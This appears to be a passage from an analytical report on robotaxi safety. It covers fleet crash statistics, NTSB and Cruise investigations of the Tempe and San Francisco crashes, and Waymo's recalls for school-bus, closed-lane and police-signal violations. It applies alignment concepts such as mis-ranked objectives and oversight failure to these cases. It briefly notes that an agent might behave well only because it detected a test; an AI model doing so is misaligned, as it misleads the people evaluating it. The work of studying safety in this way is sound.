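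The solution is *m* ≈ 6.3, so the true rate could be as high as 3.15 per 100 million miles, nearly three times Kalra and Paddock's figure for people. The same method gives a lower bound of about 0.18, a sixth of the human figure. A fleet with two crashes in 200 million miles could therefore be much safer than people or much more dangerous.

Waymo's actual record is close to this example. The company has driven too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately but includes them among the three crashes in the last row of the table. It therefore had at most three fatal crashes up to June 2026, apart from any for which it had not yet obtained a police report. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused, and a crash that killed two people would count once. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first fatal crash to January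 2025. In August 2026, after the cut-off, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

A count of fatal crashes also needs a different human benchmark from a count of deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, they would have been in about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's vehicles were in three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would be in three or fewer about 15 percent of the time by chance. With two fatal crashes, that probability would be 6 percent, still just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

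On the streets where they now drive, Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many deaths. But Waymo has already had about 183 injury crashes, enough to estimate its injury crash rate to within 15 percent. Even in a comparison deliberately unfair to Waymo, which counts all of those crashes and uses Teoh and colleagues' uncorrected human rate of 1.49 per million miles, Waymo's rate is 55 percent lower.

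### Rare situations that add up

These calculations assume that future miles will resemble past ones. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives reasons to doubt this in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He argues that driving has a *heavy tail*, meaning an enormous number of situations that are each probably too rare to appear in the training data but together too common to ignore. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if someone is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if the person is a road worker holding the sign up, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

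An invented example shows how a heavy tail of rare situations limits what a fleet can learn from its crashes. A fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 30 serious crashes. Ten come from ten common problems. The other 20 come from 20,000 rare situations, each of which the fleet meets once in a billion miles and mishandles one time in a hundred. Engineers successfully fix the cause of every crash. This eliminates the common problems but only about 20 of the 20,000 rare situations, so the fleet has about 20 serious crashes again the next year.

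Now suppose there are only 20 rare situations, each a thousand times as common. The fleet again has about 30 crashes in the first year, but only about seven in the second, after the same programme of repairs. Nobody could distinguish the two fleets by their first-year crash rates.

Koopman doesn't estimate how often rare situations of all kinds come up in real driving. He also defines edge cases very broadly, counting any mistake that isn't due to faulty equipment. Waymo answers that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet difficult situations, and that their crash rate could not be so low if they handled those situations badly. This is a good answer for driving in familiar cities, because the measured crash rate already includes rare situations about as often as they occur there. It is less convincing when the company moves to a new climate or type of road.

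Fleet crash statistics are least convincing for events that affect many cars at once. Robotaxis rely on *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle when it requests help. Koopman warns that in a power cut a large part of a fleet may request help at the same moment. The cars also run similar software and can make the same mistake together, so their miles don't fully meet the rule of three's requirement of independence. And since people help with the hardest moments, Waymo's crash rate measures the safety of the cars and their human helpers together, not how safe the software would be alone.

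### What crash rates leave out

Much dangerous or illegal driving ends without a collision. Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and entered closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing on the school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so those violations don't count toward the injury rate. The rate also leaves out an incident in Austin in March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting. The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must send to the federal government.

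Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out some collisions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported this crash to NHTSA, but the comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. This second exclusion makes the Waymo and human data comparable, but if robotaxis tended to provoke crashes among other drivers, the comparison would miss them.

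A crash rate also doesn't show why the crashes happened. NBC Bay Area reported that NHTSA's data don't record who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged from the written accounts that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they studied. That doesn't establish whether the car failed to see something, misjudged what it saw, or had a flawed objective that gave too much weight to keeping traffic moving.

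Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Two cars might both slow down near schools, one because it has learned that children run into the road and the other because it has learned to recognise a particular yellow sign. Their crash rates could be identical until they moved to a city with different signs.

### Whether a general agent has a mile

The mile is a useful unit because cars record it automatically, researchers can adjust for how hard the miles are to drive, and human drivers can be measured the same way. General agents have no comparable unit. Anthropic's study of agents counted tool calls, but one call may read a calendar and the next may delete a customer database. Counting completed tasks has a similar problem, since one may take a minute and another all day. There is also no general human benchmark. Police record car crashes, but hardly anyone records how often office workers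 send a confidential file to the wrong person.

The comparison is feasible for a single job. For example, a bank could count wrong payments per thousand for its clerks and for an agent that does the same work. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly measures how much harm a defined group of systems causes per unit of use. It estimates that reported incidents involving automated vehicles fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but the number of incidents nearly doubled because miles driven more than tripled. These figures are rough because the mileage is estimated. Part of the fall in the rate may also be due to a change in mid-2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents.

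Even with a good unit of measurement, a clean record can't rule out rare disasters. If an agent makes a million tool calls without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three catastrophes per million calls, at 95% confidence. At a billion calls a year, that bound allows 3,000 catastrophes. The bound holds only if later calls resemble the earlier ones. They won't if the agent's owner gives it more powerful tools, or if it behaved well only because it detected a test.

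## Two crash investigations: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

To find out why a car hit somebody, investigators have to work through the car's own records of that crash. They have done this in unusual detail for two crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

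### Tempe, March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash second by second. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, it was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

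To predict an object's movements, Uber's software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then worked out a path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

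| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
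| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept discarding her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because Uber had designed it to assign that goal only near crosswalks. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

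The car then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called *action suppression*, because the experimental system raised false alarms and might otherwise have braked violently for nonexistent hazards. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

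The delay probably mattered less than Uber's limits on braking. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and it needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as quickly. With that change, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

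The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched the feature off whenever it took control of the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements. The automatic braking prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the scenario on a test track with a real car, which either missed a dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

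That left only the safety driver to intervene, but her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The agency named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed those of the driver in the Tempe crash. Uber already knew that some drivers used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in the previous year. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor automation poorly and get worse at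 it as failures become rarer, so improving a driving system can make its human supervisor less reliable.

Uber changed most of these things afterwards. Its new software kept an object's history when the classification changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. The company also left Volvo's automatic braking on and put a second person back in the car. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and found that it would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking at least 4 seconds before impact.

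### San Francisco, October 2023

Most of what outsiders know about the San Francisco crash comes from Cruise. The company published a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to examine its dealings with regulators, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Quinn Emanuel's and Exponent's timelines into one.

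An empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane. The software predicts that she will be clear in time, and the car accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. |
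| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan point to a possible collision, which the software does not consider. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact. |
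| 1.78 | The car stops, with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | It detects wheel slip and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

In a blog post, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". But according to Exponent's figures, the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. A human driver could not have reacted that fast, but the industry often presents fast reactions as a main advantage of robotaxis. Koopman adds that the car may have broken California law earlier by speeding up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

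The car moved a second time because its software misidentified the type of collision. Just before the impact, the woman was so close that the car's own body largely hid her from its laser sensors. The software got her position wrong and registered a side collision. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it was programmed to leave the traffic lane. Engineers call the stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the name overstates how safe the stop is, because the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

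The car waited about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. One of its cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car eventually stopped because the trapped woman was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that making the car wait for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. He suspects Cruise wanted its cars out of the way quickly because people had criticised the cars for blocking streets. He also thinks the remote staff knew about the dragging almost at once, though Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not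 establish exactly what they saw.

### What Cruise disclosed

Cruise initially classified the crash as minor. At 3:45 the next morning, a message in the company's internal chat made clear that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and by the time Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 employees knew. At meetings with NHTSA, the California DMV and the mayor's office, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. They had decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging aloud, but a bad internet connection kept interrupting playback.

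City transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video the same day and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the dragging, and Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

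Readers of the report disagree about whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the company had intended to inform the regulators by showing them the video, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude for what went wrong. SiliconANGLE ran the story under the headline *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that Cruise misled the public, and that this became intentional at some point because the company specifically decided not to correct its first statement. He also notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the report contains almost nothing about GM's role.

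Both conclusions could be right, because the lawyers' finding is about regulators and Smith's is about the press. The evidence about regulators is mixed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the dragging from that agency. But Cruise staff said nothing when the video froze, and one employee later wrote that they were lucky the DMV hadn't asked about the car's movement. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it couldn't confirm which video the DMV had been shown. Koopman advises readers to assume that both published reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the SEC were still investigating when the reports came out.

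### The failures, link by link

| Crash | Link in the chain | Class of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The software discards the woman's history and does not expect her to cross | Unfamiliar-situation, though partly a plain lack of skill |
| Tempe | The software may brake hard only if that prevents the collision | Objective |
| Tempe | Uber's system disables Volvo's emergency braking | Oversight |
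| Tempe | The safety driver looks away, and nobody at Uber checks | Oversight |
| San Francisco | The car speeds up towards a woman in a crosswalk | Objective |
| San Francisco | The software loses track of her and registers a side impact | Unfamiliar-situation |
| San Francisco | The car pulls over without establishing where she is | Objective |
| San Francisco | Remote staff connect after the car has started to move | Oversight |
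| San Francisco | Cruise leaves the dragging out of its reports | Oversight, by people |

The first row is the most doubtful. Uber's safety drivers routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks and practised for them with motorised dummies, but Uber hadn't designed the software to anticipate them. The failure is relevant to alignment because of how the software handled its own uncertainty. Its classification of what was ahead changed repeatedly within a few seconds, a strong sign that it could not identify the object, yet the car continued at almost 45 mph.

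Uber's braking rule is a clearer case of a system pursuing a measure instead of the purpose behind it. Emergency braking exists to protect people, and a pedestrian is much better off if a car hits her at 23 mph than at 39. The rule was based only on whether there would be a collision, so it gave no weight to reducing the speed of one.

Cruise's pullover had a similar flaw. Leaving a traffic lane usually makes everyone safer, but here it made the woman's injuries worse. A better sensor would probably have prevented this dragging, because the car would have registered a frontal impact and stayed where it was. But the car would still have been programmed to move after other collisions without first checking for people underneath.

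Neither crash involved an override failure. Uber's system gave up control as soon as the safety driver turned the wheel, and there is no record of anyone ordering the Cruise car to stop while it was dragging the pedestrian. Neither system concealed information. Both cars kept detailed records, and people at Cruise left out the dragging when they described the crash. There was no interaction failure either, but Uber's attempt to prevent one contributed to the Tempe crash. To keep two braking systems from interfering with each other, Uber had turned off the one that would probably have saved the woman killed there.

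### Whether other companies learned

About eight months after the San Francisco crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning. It began to pull over, but the barrier snagged on it. The car kept going, pushing the barrier along, and scraped five parked vehicles before it stopped. Aleksandar Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes this incident and reports that NHTSA's database contains other cases, from the two years after the Cruise crash, in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

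Exponent's analysis had been public for over four months when the Waymo hit the barrier, so publishing the cause of one company's crash was evidently not enough to stop similar behaviour elsewhere. Bauranov concludes that when one company discovers a hazard, regulators should make every company test for it. But his evidence doesn't establish that the other companies ignored the lesson. He doesn't say how many such cases there were, or how often a robotaxi stayed put after hitting something. Moving can also be the right response, for instance after a light bump in a fast lane. And a company could have taught its cars to check for a trapped person but not for other trapped objects, such as a barrier.

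Cruise may also have missed a lesson from Tempe. The NTSB explained in 2019 how Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history. Four years later, Cruise's software lost a woman it had been tracking for 36 seconds. Uber had designed its software to discard the history, whereas Cruise's tracking failed, but both cars carried on as if losing track of a person posed no problem.

### Mechanism and frequency

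Because the cars record so much data, investigators can determine with some confidence how such a crash happened. They can change one factor, replay the rest and see whether the crash still happens, as Uber did with its new software and Volvo with its emergency braking. But these tests are only as trustworthy as the people who run them. Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the NTSB's vehicle automation group, and Uber supplied much of the data. Thatcham's track test is valuable partly because neither Uber nor Volvo ran it. In the San Francisco case, Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis.

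A single crash is much weaker evidence of how often crashes happen. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If one death in 50,000 trips were the only evidence, a 95 percent Poisson confidence interval for the true rate would run from one death in 2 million trips to one in 9,000. Even this wide range is misleading, because the only reason to single out this route is that someone died on it.

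Uber's earlier crashes gave little warning of the death. In the 18 months before it, Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in none did the Uber car hit a pedestrian. Uber could have learned more by counting harmless failures, such as times when the software repeatedly reclassified something in the road and the car didn't slow down. It could have looked for these in its cars' records before anyone was hurt.

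## Waymo's repeated violations and whether the repairs held

Uber and Cruise have left the robotaxi business, so nobody can check on the road whether the repairs they made after those crashes would have lasted. Waymo still operates, and since 2025 its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. At least once, a car moved when a police officer wanted it to wait. Many of the violations came after Waymo had installed a repair, so they are a good test of how well a company can fix a known fault when it has detailed records and strong reasons to fix it.

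A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, along with the repair, called the *recall remedy*. Waymo owns all the cars it has recalled and mostly repairs them with software updates, so its recalls seldom take a car off the road.

### Two goals in conflict at a school bus

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Other drivers must stop until the bus turns these signals off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or nearly stopped for a bus, then drove past it with the signals still on.

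Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. The new version sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the road.

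An invented example shows how a change to the predictions could do this. Suppose a car moves out of the way whenever its software estimates more than a 40 percent chance that it is blocking a bus. That rule is wrong at a stopped school bus, where the car must stay put even if it is certainly in the way. But the old prediction method never estimates more than 20 percent there, so the car always waits and nobody notices the flaw. Engineers then improve the predictions without changing the rule. The new method occasionally estimates 60 percent, and the car drives off.

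Waymo's repair suggests that this was a failure of objectives and not just a lack of skill. Two reasonable goals conflicted, and the software wrongly ranked making way above staying still for a bus with its signals on. The repair changed the priorities so that making way no longer comes first. The software had also predicted badly, since a bus that is loading children isn't trying to go anywhere, but under the new priorities such a prediction does no harm.

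Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour in these incidents is new, Waymo's earlier safe miles did not predict it, because the cars drove them on different software. The same could happen with any system whose makers update one part at a time, including a general agent. Such a system may also behave well for years only because nothing has yet triggered a conflict between its goals.

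### The school-bus repair

Waymo found and fixed the fault fairly quickly. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. A Waymo safety committee approved the repair on 30 October. By 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, every affected car had the repair and nobody had been hurt.

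The violations continued. On 24 November the director of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The email, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asked whether Waymo would keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall in December, but according to Koopman it refused to stop driving at those times. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses.

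By 23 January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that incidents had continued after the recall. If both counts are complete, violations became less frequent after the update but did not stop, though the two months between the counts included the winter holidays.

The district also spent a day collecting data with Waymo to help train the company's cars to stop for school buses. In March 2026 WIRED reported that the training hadn't worked. Koopman cites this as evidence that retraining can fail to fix a known problem, and he speculates that *end-to-end* learning is responsible. A network trained this way learns to drive directly from examples, and engineers may struggle to find the data that will change one faulty behavior. This may explain the failures that remained, but it doesn't fit the original fault well, since Waymo described a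 specific wrong priority and said it had changed it.

At least one later violation seems to have had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up children from the other side of the road. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

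The November update may have worked as Waymo intended that morning, since the car stopped and waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. But a car can pass a stopped school bus because of a wrong priority, a missed signal or bad advice, so repairing one cause doesn't necessarily end the violations.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy was in place, according to The Machine Record. The repair did not prevent every violation, but it may have prevented many. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months of school before the remedy date, and about eight and a half months of school followed it, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the monthly number had dropped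 by up to three quarters. Fleet growth is an unlikely explanation for the later incidents, because the recall covered slightly more vehicles than the query does.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes closed for construction. Police chased one, with a couple on board, through the construction zone, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

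In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May entries to software that had inappropriately prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different kinds of failure. Mistaking a closed lane for an open one results from an unfamiliar situation or poor perception. But if the software recognises the cones and still drives between them to avoid something else, its priorities are wrong, much like those of the cars that moved off to make way for a bus. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, suggests that a car might do this to get around a traffic jam.

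Waymo paused freeway driving again and updated the software in June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymos entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November Waymo updated the software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. These figures come from Waymo's second recall report on the problem, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving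 system, so the newer hardware had not solved the problem.

| Repair | What it changed | Next known failures |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, November 2025 | Staying stopped for a bus now outranks making way | More violations in Austin, at least one with a different apparent cause |
| Closed lanes, April 2026 | Better information about closures and response to them | Seven entries on 18 May |
| Closed lanes, June 2026 | Recognition, priorities and speed in construction zones | Eight entries from 1 October to 6 November |
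| Closed lanes, 6 November 2026 | Less exposure to closed lanes | Three entries on 9 November |

California's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into construction zones, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its examples included three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101, which Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November. If these are the three entries that Waymo dated to 9 November, and the earlier date is right, they came before the last update and can't show whether it worked. Waymo's date is probably more reliable, because the company has the cars' records.

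The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo responded by halting freeway trips everywhere else as well. That affected five of its markets: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### Police who direct traffic

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another after a collision. This one concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars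 by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

This was an override failure, because an officer is entitled to stop a car and the car did not stay stopped. It obeyed at first, so it had noticed the officer. An order to wait remains in force until somebody lifts it, even if a lorry passes between the driver and the officer, but the software most likely treated the order as lasting only while the officer was in view. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

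A second case occurred on Interstate 280 in San Francisco in early November, when highway patrol officers were carrying out a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls also being confused by a first traffic break, but slowing down anyway because a police car swerving with its lights on is clearly a signal not to overtake. The Waymo may not have recognised the manoeuvre as an order. If so, this was also an unfamiliar situation, and the safe response was to hang back.

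Making a car more obedient creates other problems. Hogan asks what it should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer sends it towards a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. A car that obeys anyone in a bright vest is easy to hijack, but requiring proof means it will sometimes ignore a real officer. Engineers can make the car favor orders to stop, since a false one usually does less harm than a false order to go, though it can still trap a passenger.

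### Remote assistance

Koopman argues that remote assistance is essential to the safety of robotaxis and that four things have to go right for it to work:

1. The car must recognise that it needs help.
2. The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant must have enough time and enough control over the car to resolve it.
4. The company must keep assistants' dangerous mistakes rare, because the car often has no way to correct them.

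He considers the first a hard technical problem, because machine learning models tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained for. It is even harder when the fault lies in the software's priorities. The cars that moved off to make way for school buses apparently registered no uncertainty. They had a goal, a prediction and a clear action to take. Remote assistance can help when a car can't identify what is in front of it, but a car that acts on the wrong priority with high confidence won't request help.

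In the January case in Austin, the car did request help, and it sent the right question. It is unclear whether the assistant had a poor view of the bus or saw it clearly and made a mistake. Koopman considers it unreasonable to expect a car to detect an assistant's error in time when the car requested help because it was uncertain. That is true of detecting the error, but the car's uncertainty is also evidence, and the software could still use it after the assistant answers.

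Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus has its signals on at 70 percent, and assistants get such questions wrong one time in 50, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives the chance that the signals are on after all:

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

That is about one in 22, far too high when children may be crossing. A second "No" from another assistant would lower it to about one in 1,000 if the two make mistakes independently, but they may not if both are looking at the same blurred picture. The car could also wait, which usually takes a minute or so. These numbers are invented, but they show that an assistant who is right 98 percent of the time isn't reliable enough to settle such a question alone.

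Waymo says that its assistants, who work in the United States and abroad, must have a licence to drive a car or van, and that it reviews their records for traffic offences. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* reports this, along with Senator Ed Markey's concern that overseas staff may be working from out-of-date information and may not have American licences. The wrong answer in January came from Michigan, so hiring only in the United States would not have prevented it. Checking driving records also doesn't test how well someone reads a video image under time pressure.

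In December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had led to delays. This was an interaction failure, because stopping to check was sensible for each car but harmful when so many did it at once.

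A small calculation shows how suddenly such a system can become overloaded. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car requests help once every two hours of driving. If a request takes a minute to answer, 12 assistants can handle 720 an hour, well above the 400 that arrive. Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every 12 minutes of driving. The cars would send 4,000 requests an hour if they all kept moving, but most end up in the queue. The assistants can still release only 720 cars an hour, and each drives for 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, before it stops again. At any time, about 720 × 0.2 = 144 cars are moving and 656 are stopped, and each stop lasts 55 minutes on average.

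It could be worse in a real city, because stopped cars block intersections and put other cars in more situations they can't handle. A company could hire more assistants, but it would need 67 just to keep up with 4,000 requests an hour, and most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also program the cars to request help less often in a power cut, but they would then cross more dark intersections unaided and sometimes make mistakes.

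| Case | What happened to the request for help | What went wrong, in Koopman's terms |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Apparently none, since the software calculated that the car should move | The car did not recognise that it needed help |
| School bus, January 2026 | The assistant gave a wrong answer | An assistant's mistake, perhaps from a poor view of the situation |
| Closed freeway lanes, May 2026 | Apparently none before the cars entered | The car did not recognise that it needed help; assistants may also have had too little control |
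| Police hand signals | Apparently none when the officer disappeared from view | The car did not recognise that it needed help |
| San Francisco power failure | Many requests came at once | The assistants had too little time |

The Cruise crash resembles the power failure in this respect, because Cruise's staff connected too late. Most of the cases, though, went wrong before any person was involved, so better training for assistants would have made little difference in them.

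### Waymo's defence

In a statement quoted by Wilkins, Waymo describes its recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it moves into more complex driving environments. When the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Washington Times that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Waymo also points to its low crash rates, and it reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane cases.

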